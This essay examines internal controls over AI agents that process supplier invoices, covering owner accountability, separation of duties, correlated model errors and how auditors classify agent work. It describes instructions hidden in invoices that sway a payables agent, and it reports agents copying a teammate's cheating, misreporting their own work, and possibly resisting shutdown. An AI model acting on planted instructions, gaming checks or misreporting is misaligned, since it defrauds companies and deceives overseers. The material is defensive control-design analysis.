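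Penalties can work while a system is still learning. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes simulated pricing programs that learn by trial and error and can drift into collusion. When researchers penalized the programs for charging more than the market average, collusion fell sharply, and a large penalty brought it close to zero. The penalty works here because the learning process tries to reduce it. A company that buys a finished model usually can't train it this way, though the model's developer can. The company can do something related by giving agents with poor records fewer high-value transactions.

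### The accountable owner

Prevention and retraining limit the damage, but principle 5 also requires someone to answer for it, usually the agent's accountable owner. COSO says this owner should have the authority to make changes, and Uniqus makes owners accountable for evidence, exceptions and recovery as well as outcomes.

Checking all 10,000 monthly invoices at five minutes each would take about 830 hours, but the accounts-payable manager works about 160 hours a month. An owner accountable for every payment is therefore responsible for thousands of decisions that nobody could have examined.

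The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can end up taking the blame, even if they had little power to prevent the failure. She calls this position a "moral crumple zone" because it protects the system and those who built it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. A company may be tempted to name an owner for an AI agent and stop there, because building controls costs much more.

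Defenders of ownership can reply that an owner answers for the agent's design and limits, not for each transaction. Accountability already works this way for people higher up. The manager of an all-human payables department did not see every invoice, and under section 302 the chief financial officer answers for the design of controls without having performed them. An owner can fairly answer for the payment limit, the configuration they approved, the samples they took, the alerts they followed up, and how soon they stopped the agent when something went wrong. The deterrence condition holds for these duties because the owner, unlike the agent, has a job and a reputation to lose.

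I think the reply succeeds, but only if the owner has time for those duties. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 invoices a month, holds 3% of them for a decision, and passes on another 200 that exceed its limit. At ten minutes each, these 500 invoices take about 83 hours a month, and rechecking a sample of 100 others takes about eight more. That is more than half of the owner's working time. If a large supplier changes its invoice format and the share of held invoices doubles, the total rises to about 142 hours, and the owner will start approving invoices without reading them. The company should decide in advance how many held invoices trigger extra staff or a smaller workload for the agent.

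The owner also needs control over the agent. If the IT department edits the agent's instructions and the vendor replaces its model, the accounts-payable manager who owns it answers for changes that others made. Uniqus recommends naming separate business, technology, control and risk-acceptance owners, which describes the work more accurately but lets each of the four blame the others. One of them should have the power to stop the agent without asking the rest. The agent also needs its own login, because if it uses the manager's, the records will show that the manager released 8,000 payments.

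Rewards can undermine the accountability of an agent's owner. COSO suggests tying people's performance objectives to accuracy, safety and compliance as well as to how widely staff adopt AI. If the manager who owns an invoice agent earns a bonus based mainly on the share of invoices it clears without help, that manager has a personal reason to raise the agent's limit and loosen its tolerances. The bonus would then put the manager under the excessive pressure that principle 5 warns about.

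Even a careful owner of an AI agent will sometimes face a loss that no one could reasonably have prevented. A company can blame a clerk who steals, even if the supervisor did everything right, but there may be no one to blame when an agent invents a record despite its owner's care. The company then bears the loss and fixes the control. Punishing the owner would mostly teach other managers to refuse the role.

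### Should an AI have something to lose?

Legal scholars disagree about whether the law should try to make AI systems themselves respond to sanctions. Kolt argues against simply applying the tools that govern human agents to AI agents. Bonuses and penalties address motivation, he writes, while AI agents often fail for lack of competence. Giving them self-interest could make matters worse. An agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with the company it works for, and one that valued its freedom might resist being shut down.

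One alternative he discusses is a presumption of disloyalty, which an agent would have to rebut by explaining how its actions serve the user. In accounts payable, that could mean holding each payment until the agent justifies it. The evidence would have to come from records the agent can't edit, because many agents in *AgentDecept* misreported their own work.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, take the opposite approach, though they write about future systems that match human abilities, pursue their own goals and could come into violent conflict with people. They agree that threats alone won't work. Such a system would already expect its owner to switch it off or reprogram it if their goals differed, so a further penalty would do little to deter it because it already expects to lose everything.

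They propose letting these systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. In their example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so any peaceful split that gives each more than 40% leaves both better off. Contracts make such bargains possible, and repeated trade makes peace worth more over time. The law could also stop recognizing an AI's property if the AI used its wealth to become more dangerous, so the AI would have something to lose.

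The argument doesn't extend to a payables agent, and Salib and Goldstein don't claim that it does. They expect rights to make little difference for systems that people can easily control. At the invented company, giving the agent property could even do harm, because it would raise G along with L. The agent currently has no use for the proceeds of a false $20,000 invoice, but it would if it had its own bank account.

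A company's contract with an AI agent's vendor could require the vendor to repay losses when the agent breaks a written rule, such as a ban on splitting invoices. The vendor would then have a financial reason to fix the agent, and unlike the agent, it can be sued.

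## Authority limits and the separation of duties

A company that cannot punish an agent can still restrict what the agent can do. Under principle 2 of the COSO framework, the board oversees internal control, and in practice it approves a policy on who may commit the company's money and how much. Under principle 3, management delegates that authority, so a chief financial officer might approve payments of $1 million and an accounts-payable manager $100,000. Under principle 10, the company selects control activities. One point of focus there is segregation of duties, which can divide the handling of each payment among several people so that none of them can steal without an accomplice.

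### Limits designed for human speed

The invented company's agent may release up to $25,000 per payment, much as a clerk might. A clerk also has an unwritten limit, because a person gets through perhaps 100 invoices a day. The agent releases about 380 payments per working day. If all of them were wrong and close to $25,000, the company would wrongly pay out about $9.5 million in a day, more than twice its annual materiality threshold of $4 million.

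An agent therefore needs limits on totals as well. A cap of $3 million a day would allow a normal day's $2.4 million but stop a runaway agent before its first day's errors became material. A weekly limit per supplier would catch a $40,000 invoice that the agent paid in two halves. But every extra limit sends more invoices to the accounts-payable manager, so the weekly limits should reflect what each supplier normally bills.

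Uniqus Consultech recommends that companies enforce agents' authority limits through technical controls, starting with a few absolute rules: no unregistered agents, no changes to bank details without independent authorization, and no payments above an approved limit.

According to COSO, a board needs regular reports on generative AI and must be able to challenge assumptions and request independent validation. Uniqus also recommends that management report to the audit committee the value and volume of what agents process. Volume matters because a $25,000 limit doesn't show whether the agent makes 8,000 payments a month or 80,000.

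### Why collusion is hard for people and unnecessary for agents

Suppose a clerk wants to steal $20,000 with a false invoice and needs a supervisor's approval. The clerk has to propose the theft to the supervisor, who may report it, and then share the money, perhaps equally. If the chance of being reported is 50% and dismissal would cost the clerk $130,000 in earnings, asking has an expected cost of $65,000, while the clerk's share would be $10,000.

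Some people collude anyway. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, an Association of Certified Fraud Examiners study of 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, reports that frauds by three or more people caused median losses almost six times those caused by lone perpetrators. Larger thefts may need more people, but the gap is also consistent with separation of duties limiting how much one person can steal.

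Two agents built on one model usually work toward the same target, so neither gains by exposing the other. An agent therefore risks nothing by suggesting a shortcut to the other. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied a teammate's cheating without anyone proposing it.

Agents can also fail together without colluding. If a model misreads a certain supplier's credit notes as invoices, a second copy will probably misread them too, and both will approve them.

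### How one agent comes to hold all four duties

The invented company's agent performs all four duties for the $4,800 packaging invoice. It initiates the payment by turning the supplier's PDF into a proposed payment, authorizes it by approving the proposal, and records it by posting the entry to the ledger. It also has custody, because it can send money from the company's bank account.

Splitting the work among four agents doesn't help much if a fifth directs them. KPMG describes an orchestrator, an agent that delegates matching, research into discrepancies and supplier correspondence to specialized agents and then routes the result for approval. An orchestrator without permission to make payments could still tell the paying agent to pay. Unless the paying agent checks the ledger or another record itself, it will carry out a bad instruction as readily as a good one. Uniqus warns that a user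 access review alone doesn't show what an agent can do through its tools.

An orchestrator may also choose who checks its work. In one of COSO's examples, an AI workflow sent control-testing papers to a junior staffer because someone had mislabeled the staffer's expertise. A payables orchestrator optimized for speed could learn to send held invoices to whichever approver clears them fastest. KPMG suggests asking whether the orchestrator can pick the model for each task. If it can, it might run the agent that prepares a payment and the agent that checks it on the same model without anyone's approval.

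Shared logins make it harder to see whether duties are separated. Accounting systems often enforce segregation by comparing user names, so that whoever entered an invoice cannot approve it. If every agent logs in through one service account (a login that belongs to software), the names always match, and someone will probably exempt the account from the rule. After a bad payment, the log shows the same name for the entry, the approval and the release, so an investigator can't tell which agent acted, or whether an employee who knew the password did.

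Uniqus gives each production agent its own identity with only the access it needs, and prohibits agents from using people's credentials. If one identity has to serve several functions, the log should record the function, version and approver for each action.

### When every platform's controls pass

Separate logins on separate systems can still leave a gap in control. Acciarri and Sullivan give the example of four agents whose deals cost more in commission than they earned. When a deal closed in Salesforce, the agent in Oracle posted the revenue before the full cost of outside services was visible, and the agent in Workday raised commission tiers and brought bonuses forward because of the same deal. No one noticed the problem until someone analyzed the margins by hand.

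Acciarri and Sullivan recommend judging segregation of duties along the whole chain. Doing so here would have revealed that connected software could close a deal, book it, make purchases for it and award a commission on it. That might not have stopped the loss, because each step was legitimate. A rule that compared each commission with the deal's margin after outside costs, before the company paid the commission, would have stopped it.

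The three-way match in accounts payable has a similar weakness. It works because purchasing, the warehouse and payables each write their own document. If one agent drafts the purchase order from a supplier's quote, another logs the delivery from the supplier's shipping notice, and a third matches the invoice, all three documents rely on information from the supplier. They will agree even if the goods never arrived.

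### The arithmetic of two checks

Let p be the probability that one check misses a bad invoice. Let r be the correlation between two checks' misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both checks always miss the same invoices. If each check misses with probability p, then

P(both miss) = p² + r × p(1 − p)

If two checks each miss an error with probability p, the probability that both miss it is p² plus the covariance of the two misses. The p² is the probability that both would miss if the checks were unrelated, and the covariance measures how much more often the misses coincide than chance would predict.

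With p = 2% and r = 0, both checks would miss 4 of 10,000 bad invoices (0.04%). With r = 0.6, they would miss about 122 (1.2%). Dividing the rate at which both checks miss by p gives the chance that the second check misses an invoice the first has missed, which is p + r(1 − p). At r = 0.6 this is about 61%, so a check that catches 98% of bad invoices by itself catches only about 39% of those the first check missed.

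Recent studies have measured how often models fail together, though not on invoices. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents ran on the same Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed, and their failures had a correlation of 0.92. The handoff may explain some of that overlap, since poor work by the first agent makes the second's job harder. But when three agents worked on each mission and two had to succeed, the failures of two copies of the model still overlapped on about 84%. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the association, and using a different vendor as well made no reliable further difference. A buyer should therefore ask which model a checker runs on, not just which company sells it.

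Different models still share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where unrelated errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli calculates the number of independent votes that k judges are worth as

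k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

which gives about 2.2 for the nine. However many similar judges a company added, the total would stay below 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help*, found average correlations of 0.46 and 0.38 among 15 newer models on two sets of questions.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more correlated errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. If each check's miss rate, p, fell from 2% to 1% while the correlation between their misses, r, rose from 0.4 to 0.6, both checks would miss 60 of 10,000 bad invoices instead of 82. If their errors were unrelated, halving p would cut joint misses by three quarters.

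A majority vote among models doesn't reliably improve accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

People's errors are correlated too, but probably less. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while citing 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The 0.77 probably overstates the models' similarity, because the errors on each question are all measured against the same outcome, which makes even unrelated forecasters' errors move together.

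The table applies the formula with p = 2%.

| Correlation of misses | Roughly what it represents | Missed by both, per 10,000 bad invoices | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unrelated checks | 4 | 98% |
| 0.4 | Two different models | 82 | 59% |
| 0.6 | Two unusually similar models | 122 | 39% |
| 0.92 | Two copies of one model | 184 | 8% |

These figures are illustrations, because correlations measured on hard tasks may not hold for checks that fail only 2% of the time. If a more realistic 100 invoices a month were bad, about ten a year would get past both checks at r = 0.4. They would cost roughly $50,000, far below the threshold for materiality.

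The larger danger is a flaw that affects a whole class of invoices at once, and averages over pairs of models can hide it. In a larger test, Chen found that all 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of a set of math problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs.

### Giving the checker something to check against

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) came closest to the payables problem. It had three small models accept or reject factual claims, some with a changed number or a swapped name, like an invoice with the wrong amount or supplier. The models' misses had a correlation of 0.40 for numbers and 0.37 for names. All three accepted 15.9% of the changed numbers that a stronger model could detect, about three times the rate expected if their errors were unrelated. If a company sent invoices to a person only when its models disagreed, nobody would review the errors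 that all the models accepted.

Zhou and Lin then gave the same three models a trusted text to check each claim against, and the models no longer unanimously accepted any of these false claims. In payables, the purchase order and the receiving record can serve as the trusted text. This suggests paying for good records before a third model.

A reference text helps only with errors it can expose. When the false claims contradicted themselves, the models accepted 13.8% of them with a reference, but only 1.3% by majority vote without one. Similarly, an invoice can match a genuine order and a falsified receiving record, so it matters who can write to those records.

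### Rebuilding the separation

Segregation of duties stops any one actor from completing a theft, and it has a second person review the work. Separate permissions can still prevent the theft when every agent runs on the same model, because the system blocks an unauthorized action regardless of the model's output. They don't provide independent review, which needs a different kind of check.

Uniqus proposes dividing duties by capability. The agent that interprets documents is separate from the one that posts entries, and the one that posts cannot alter reference data such as supplier records. Payments are released only after independent authorization and fixed checks that the proposing agent can neither satisfy by itself nor change. The invented company could divide the work like this:

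| Who or what | May | May not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading agent | Extract invoice details, propose a match and an account | Post entries, edit supplier records, instruct the bank |
| Inquiry agent | Email the warehouse and suppliers about mismatches | Change the receiving record, release an invoice |
| Rule-based program | Redo the match, screen for duplicates, apply limits, post what passes | Change its own rules |
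| Payment program | Pay posted invoices to the bank account on file | Approve invoices, change bank accounts |
| Two employees who maintain supplier records | Change bank details together after verifying them | Enter or approve invoices |
| Accounts-payable manager | Decide held invoices and those above $25,000 | Change prompts, limits or tolerances alone |
| System administrator | Make changes to settings that finance has approved | Approve or release payments |

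When the invoice lists 48 cartons but the warehouse recorded 46, the rule-based program holds it. The inquiry agent emails the warehouse, and an employee there finds the late delivery note and corrects the receiving record. The program runs the match again and releases the invoice. The agent still follows up on the mismatch, but a weak explanation no longer gets the supplier paid, because the payment now depends on the warehouse's record. If the warehouse doesn't answer, the manager decides.

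This control causes delay and more work for the warehouse. The company could reduce both with a fixed tolerance. The two missing cartons cost $200, so a tolerance of $250 per invoice would let this one through without an inquiry. If 300 mismatched invoices a month each used the whole tolerance, the company would lose at most $900,000 a year, well below $4 million. But suppliers may learn the tolerance and overbill by slightly less, so someone should look for suppliers whose small mismatches always favor them.

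The division of duties also doesn't prevent an agent from leaving an invoice out. Uniqus addresses this with a daily count that compares invoices received through each channel with invoices processed. Someone also has to review a sample of the account coding, which the match doesn't cover.

When payments follow fixed rules, the person who can change the rules has the most power over payables. An administrator who raises the tolerance to $5,000 affects thousands of payments, while a clerk who approves a false invoice affects one. COSO recommends that the people who configure AI not be the ones who review its output, and that several people approve configuration changes. In its example of an agent that posts reconciliations, changing the posting threshold also triggers a check of a sample of later transactions. With these controls, fraud through the settings at the invented company would require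 an administrator and someone in finance to collude, and both would risk losing their jobs.

### Documents that sway the agent

Under Principle 8, management should assess how fraud could happen. Someone who wants a clerk to pay a false invoice has to bribe or deceive the clerk. A bribe creates a witness, and a suspicious clerk may phone the supplier. With an agent, instructions hidden in the invoice may be enough. The attempt takes almost no effort, and the attacker can repeat it with new wording. Text that works on one company's agent may also work at other companies that use the same model.

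A second agent that reads the same PDF offers weak protection, because the text may influence both agents. The checker should use evidence that the supplier didn't write. At the hypothetical company, the rule-based program receives only the extracted amounts and numbers, and compares them with the order, the receiving record and the bank account on file.

Uniqus recommends screening documents for embedded instructions and limiting agents to a fixed list of actions. Screening will miss some of these instructions, so the limits determine how much harm they can do. If the agent that reads invoices can't post entries, make payments or edit supplier records, a manipulated invoice can still lead it to make a bad proposal, but the program then tests that proposal like any other.

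Uniqus also recommends that the fraud risk assessment cover adjustments that agents can propose at machine speed, such as credit memos and write-offs, and any route, however indirect, by which an agent could reach the supplier file. An agent could reach it through employees, for example, if a manipulated document led the inquiry agent to email the people who maintain supplier records that the packaging firm had confirmed a new bank account. They might doubt a stranger's email but trust one from the company's own system.

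They should therefore phone the supplier on a number the company had before the request, and hold its payments until they verify the change. Uniqus also recommends an alert whenever an agent tries to change bank details itself. An agent without permission to do so has no ordinary reason to try, so even one alert deserves an investigation.

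## Whether an agent's work counts as an automated or a manual control

A company that divides payables between agents, programs and people still has to describe each control to its auditor, including whether it is automated or manual. Auditors test the two differently because conventional software, unlike a person, handles the same input the same way every time. An AI agent is also software, but it doesn't reliably do this.

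### Three types of control

An automated control is performed by software the same way each time. KPMG adds in its handbook that this continues until someone changes the program logic or overrides the control. One of KPMG's examples is a system that approves invoices that match the purchase order and the goods, and flags the rest. The invented company's block on agent payments above $25,000 is also an automated control.

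A person performs a manual control. Before changing the packaging firm's bank account, for example, two employees phone the firm on a number they already have. People can skip such a step, and KPMG warns management not to assume they will apply it consistently.

Many controls that look manual depend on software. Suppose the accounts-payable manager reviews a system report of held invoices every Monday and decides which to pay. If the report omits 20 invoices, she can't catch the omission by reading it more carefully. Auditors call her review an IT-dependent manual control. KPMG prefers to count two controls here, one that produces the report and one in which a person acts on it, because each addresses a different risk.

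KPMG considers automated controls better suited to large volumes of recurring transactions with errors that are easy to define. It recommends manual controls for work that needs judgment, unusual transactions, and errors that are hard to predict. The payables agent's work fits both descriptions. The agent handles 10,000 recurring invoices a month, but its advantage over conventional software is in handling the few hundred that don't match.

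### What the label changes in an audit

Under AS 2201, the more risk an auditor sees in a control, the more evidence the auditor needs that it works. The PCAOB lists factors to weigh, including how much judgment the control takes, how competent the people performing it are, and whether it relies on a person or is automated. The PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk if the IT general controls around it work. These controls cover access, program changes and daily operations, and they keep a system running as designed.

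| | Automated | Manual | IT-dependent manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example in payables | Fixed rules match the invoice, order and receipt | Employees phone a supplier to verify its bank account | The manager reviews a report of held invoices |
| Assessed risk | Generally lower | Rises with the judgment involved | Depends on both the report and the reviewer |
| Amount of testing | Often very little | A sample, larger if the control runs often | A sample of reviews, plus work on the report |
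| IT general controls | Essential | Little bearing on the control itself | Usually matter for the report |
| Performer's authority and competence | No person to assess | The auditor assesses them | The auditor assesses the reviewer's |

The last row has the most awkward consequences for agents. KPMG defines authority as the ability to challenge the people who run a process and correct its results. In its example, an accounting associate reviews journal entries, some of which the associate's own supervisor posted. This control is badly designed, even if the associate is careful. For competence, KPMG looks at education, experience, earlier results and professional licenses. Of these, only earlier results help much in judging an agent.

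An auditor needs to know both who can change the agent's prompts and whether the agent can recognize a doubtful delivery note. If the company calls the agent's matching automated, the auditor will examine who can change the prompts but will have little reason to ask about the agent's competence. If the company calls the matching manual, the auditor will ask about competence and draw a larger sample, but may never check who can change the prompts.

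### The case for calling it automated

An agent runs on an IT system and no person performs its steps, so it seems to fit KPMG's basic definition of an automated control. KPMG's *AI and automation in financial reporting* (2024), a guide for companies, refers to "automated controls performed by Intelligent Tools", a term that includes AI. In one example, a machine-learning tool checks royalty statements and uses staff's thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback to learn which variances need investigating. KPMG classifies the tool's matching and flagging as an automated control.

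The best argument for the automated label is that a company can control changes to an agent much as it controls changes to a program. It can restrict who edits the prompt, test each new version and restore the old one, none of which it can do with a clerk. COSO wants companies to put models and their settings under the same access and change controls as other IT assets. Uniqus Consultech calls an untracked prompt edit "an unauthorized program change that happens to be written in English". The automated label directs auditors to these controls, which are also the most likely to reveal that a vendor has replaced the model.

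An agent may not meet the other half of KPMG's definition, that software performs the control the same way until someone changes it. It may accept a delivery note on Tuesday and question an identical one on Wednesday, with no change to its configuration. KPMG's royalty tool also fits the definition poorly, since its behavior can shift with each round of feedback.

In KPMG's handbook, a system configuration performs the three-way match. KPMG's 2026 paper on agentic workflows instead describes an agent that matches documents in several formats, guided by business rules that a user or another agent gives it as instructions. A configured rule holds an unmatched invoice every time, but an agent instructed to hold it will only usually do so. KPMG does not classify the agent's match as automated or manual.

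The handbook's chapter on AI doesn't settle the matter either. KPMG writes there that companies may use AI and automation to "autonomously execute control activities", including data validation and exception handling, and that these tools often enhance or replace manual controls. It doesn't specify which type of control the replacement is. But it gives separate examples of AI and automation. In its examples of exception handling, automation follows preset rules to send exceptions to the right person, while AI resolves them "without human involvement".

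### The case for calling it manual

None of these firms calls an agent's own work a manual control, but there is a serious argument for doing so. Auditors label controls to decide how to test them, so how the performer behaves should matter more than whether it is a person. Handling the invoice for 48 cartons, when the warehouse recorded only 46, takes judgment about an error that nobody defined in advance, and KPMG assigns such work to manual controls. KPMG's warning about inconsistent people also applies to agents, since the models that Benchek and colleagues tested rarely solved an accounting task on every attempt. An auditor who treated the agent like a clerk would test more of its work and ask whether it was competent, and both are sensible precautions.

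Two publications come close to this view. KPMG's guide compares a person's review of AI output to a manager's review of a preparer's documentation, which puts the AI in the role of a junior employee. COSO wants companies to treat generative AI's outputs as claims that need validation, much as a supervisor would treat a new clerk's work.

The comparison between an agent and a clerk fails over time. A sample of a clerk's work from March is useful evidence about October because the clerk is still roughly the same person. If the vendor replaces the agent's model in June, the March sample may be of little use. Auditors consider changes in key personnel, but a company without change controls may not notice a new model the way it would notice a clerk leaving.

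Authority doesn't carry over well from people to agents either. An agent can place a hold on an invoice, but the hold has little effect if a manager can release the invoice by typing a different instruction. The agent has authority only insofar as the payment system enforces its holds, and that enforcement is an automated control.

### The case for a category of its own

If an agent's work is too variable to count as an automated control and isn't manual because no person does it, a separate category seems more accurate. Auditors could then require change controls, repeated testing and a check on competence together. COSO's suggestion that the definition of a control failure may need to evolve also implies that the existing types don't quite fit.

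KPMG (2024) comes closest of any firm to adopting such a category, with a slide that shows "Artificial intelligence controls" next to manual, semi-automated, data analytical, configured and bot-based controls. But the slide lists options for improving controls and doesn't cover how an auditor would test any of them.

Uniqus writes that AI-specific controls "are not a third, mutually exclusive category". In its view, a control over an agent may be a general control, an automated control or an IT-dependent manual control, depending on its objective. For instance, restricting who can edit a prompt is a general control. A program that recalculates the agent's totals is an automated control, and a manager's review of flagged invoices is an IT-dependent manual control.

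This objection seems right. A category based on technology would group an assistant that drafts a supplier email with an agent that releases $24,000, although the two need very different amounts of testing. It would also group a model that reads a smudged total with a conventional program that adds up the same invoice, if both ran inside one product.

### Splitting the match into steps

Under Uniqus's approach, a company scopes and tests each control according to the risk and the objective, not whether the control is labeled automated or manual. Fixed rules handle anything a calculation can settle, and an independent review covers judgments. The company classifies each step of the workflow and doesn't need to classify the agent.

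At the invented company, the three-way match would divide like this:

| Step | What settles it | Who or what does it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the quantity, price and total from the PDF | The document | Reading agent | Compare a sample with the original PDFs |
| Check that quantity times price equals the total | Calculation | Program | As an automated control |
| Decide which order line "Pkg ctn lg" refers to | Judgment | Reading agent proposes | Compare with answers that staff have agreed |
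| Compare the quantity and price with the order and the receipt | Calculation | Program | As an automated control |
| Explain the two missing cartons | Judgment, then a count | Inquiry agent asks; a warehouse employee checks and corrects the record | As a manual control, by checking the corrections |
| Apply the payment limit and repeat the match | Calculation | Program | As an automated control |

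For the packaging invoice, the program multiplies 48 by $100 and gets $4,800, which matches the total. It then compares 48 with the 46 on the receiving record and holds the invoice. The auditor can test both calculations without knowing anything about the model.

The judgment steps need outcome tests, which compare the agent's results with the right answers, regardless of how the agent reached its results. The person who supplies the answers must use evidence that the agent didn't produce. To test the choice of order line, a clerk could take 100 invoices and find the right lines without seeing the agent's proposals. A lucky guess can still pass an outcome test, which was EY's objection to relying on recorded outcomes. The company can reduce that problem by including invoices with false explanations, so that an agent that accepts any explanation will fail.

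Testing the rules, however thoroughly, doesn't show that their inputs are reliable. Suppose the reading agent has seen the receiving record and "corrects" the invoice to 46 cartons and $4,600. The program's arithmetic works, the quantities agree and the company pays, though nobody has found out what happened to the other two cartons. The reading agent should therefore see only the invoice. Similarly, in COSO's example, an agent posts an entry only when its match confidence exceeds a set threshold. The comparison with the threshold is a fixed rule, but the confidence score doesn't come from one, so the company also has to check that high scores go with correct matches.

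Some work that needs judgment at first can later be done by rule. Uniqus lists partial receipts, unit conversions, invoices without a purchase order and timing differences as the difficult parts of accounts payable. If a supplier bills four cases and the warehouse counts 48 cartons, someone has to work out that a case holds 12. Once an employee has confirmed this, the company can put it in a conversion table, and the next such invoice needs only a multiplication. As the company adds more of these rules, the agent should have less to decide.

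Splitting the work between an agent and fixed routines works well in payables, where calculations settle much of it. It achieves less for accruals, which are costs that a company records before the invoice arrives. In Uniqus's example, an agent reads service agreements, identifies what the company owes and drafts the entry, while fixed routines calculate the amount. Testing the calculation doesn't show whether the company owes anything, which is the hard part to determine.

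Outcome tests can also catch such errors late. In one case COSO describes, an accounting team used generative AI to accrue expenses from past invoice patterns. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the model recorded no accrual for the month. The team found the omission only when it compared actual and expected figures at month-end. The late discovery delayed the close and contributed to an adjustment the following month. The team then added alerts for changed billing patterns and had the controller review the accrual logic at every close.

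### When a person redoes the work

The type of control also depends on what people do with the agent's output. Under COSO's working definition, management relies on an AI system when it uses the system's output as evidence that an ICFR control is well designed or works. In COSO's two examples, AI matches journal entries to supporting documents. Management relies on the AI if it approves a posting based on the match alone, but not if a control owner repeats the match on all or a sample of the items and documents the review.

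The same agent at the invented company could fall on either side:

- The accounts-payable manager approves a list of matches that the agent prepared. The company relies on the agent, so the agent's matching is part of the control.
- A clerk takes each invoice, order and receiving record and does the match again before anyone posts it. The company relies on the clerk. The control is manual, and the agent is a drafting tool.
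- A clerk does this for 100 of the 10,000 invoices. By COSO's wording, this also counts as non-reliance.

According to KPMG's guide, a company relies on a manual control if a person reviews or redoes AI output before it moves on through the process. In one of KPMG's examples, generative AI drafts a note to the financial statements, a staff accountant independently verifies it, and the accounting manager's existing review stays the same. KPMG also suggests a policy on when people must be involved, such as a ban on managers using AI to review AI output. Without such a rule, a control that looks manual could actually be one model checking another.

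The 100-invoice sample is harder to accept as non-reliance, because the company posts the other 9,900 invoices based on the agent's matches. If the agent matched 1% of invoices wrongly, about 100 a month worth $500,000, the sample would contain one of them on average and none in more than a third of months. The sample tests the agent but can't replace its work on the remaining invoices. COSO says expectations for evidence may be proportionately lower without reliance, but a company that checks only 1% of matches would be wise to keep the fuller records that reliance calls for.

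Redoing the match doesn't necessarily take the agent out of scope, either. Uniqus treats an agent as part of a company's financial controls if it initiates, authorizes or records a transaction, changes reference data such as supplier records, or produces information that a control uses. An agent that only suggests matches to a clerk may have a small part in ICFR. If it also releases payments, it stays in scope even when a clerk checks every match the next morning, because the payments have already gone out by then.

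Elggren, Qiu and Norton (2026), in *AI for ICFR*, describe a similar position held by Crowe, an accounting firm. When a person approves each output before use, human review is the primary control and the AI is an assistive tool. When people only monitor an agent and step in on exceptions, the automated process is part of the control and may need IT general controls, depending on how much the company relies on it. They add that companies don't yet widely use this second kind of agent in financial processes, because ownership and governance are harder to define.

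### What the PCAOB and the SEC have said

The standards don't classify an agent's work as either an automated or a manual control. The PCAOB's *AS 2110*, on identifying risks of misstatement, requires auditors to understand how much a company uses manual and automated controls, and it recognizes manual controls that depend on IT. It has no separate type for software whose results vary. The amendments to AS 2201 that take effect on December 15, 2026, come from a project on audit firms' quality control and don't change the distinction.

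Regulators have shown interest in AI controls but have not ruled on whether an agent's work is an automated or a manual control. According to Uniqus' *Internal Controls Over Generative AI* (2026), the PCAOB's 2026 inspection priorities signal more attention to how auditors evaluate AI and automated tools at the companies they audit. At the SEC, Michal Dusza's office was planning reminders and questions, not detailed rules, as of June. An auditor could take both into account and still classify the payables agent's work as either automated or manual.

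Elggren and colleagues advise companies to talk to their external auditors early, so that both agree on reliance, evidence and planned testing. The invented company should have that conversation before the agent goes live. If it lists the whole match as an automated control and the auditor learns in November that a model performs half of it, there may be too little of the year left to test those steps another way.

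## Testing a control once when outputs vary

When a company and its auditor agree that a control is automated, the auditor often tests it on a single example of each kind of transaction. Auditors call this a test of one. It saves a lot of work, but it can badly mislead them if a model performs part of the control.

### Why one test can be enough

Suppose an auditor is testing the invented company's block on agent payments above $25,000 and finds that the system refused a payment of $25,001 and released one of $24,999. A program that compares every amount with the same limit will apply the same rule to the month's other payments.

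That inference needs two premises. The first is that the program behaves the same way over time, so that a result from March holds in October. IT general controls support this premise. The second is that the program treats all transactions of one kind alike, so that a result for the packaging firm's invoice holds for the trucking firm's. The program's logic, which an auditor can read, supports this premise.

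Benchmarking lets an auditor rely on the result in later years. The PCAOB allows it in AS 2201 because fully automated controls generally don't break down through human failure. The auditor may skip the test in a later year if the general controls over program changes, access and computer operations are effective and still tested, and if the auditor verifies that the control hasn't changed since it was last tested (the baseline). One form of evidence that it hasn't changed is a report of the dates on which each program in use was compiled.

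A control can also depend on data outside the program. In the standard's example, a program that calculates interest income needs an intact table of rates. If someone corrupts the table, the unchanged program gives wrong answers.

The auditor eventually has to renew the baseline. The standard sets no period but lists factors to weigh, including whether the business has changed in a way that stops the control from working. For example, a program written for positive amounts may fail once credits start to appear in the account. Protiviti (2022), a consultancy, says three years is generally considered appropriate, and that controls in high-risk areas such as revenue typically can't be benchmarked.

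Under AS 2201, a control is better suited to benchmarking if the auditor can match it to a defined program, the application rarely changes, and reliable compilation dates are available. The rule-based program that redoes the invented company's three-way match could meet all three criteria. A model hosted by a provider would have difficulty meeting any of them, because nobody can point to the lines of code that make it accept a delivery note, the provider may update it, and the customer gets no report of compilation dates.

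According to the standard, benchmarking can also work especially well for purchased software whose vendor doesn't let customers modify the source code. Customers can't modify a hosted model either, but its provider can.

### Why the same invoice can get two answers

A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, then picking one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable option, so in theory the same input always produces the same output.

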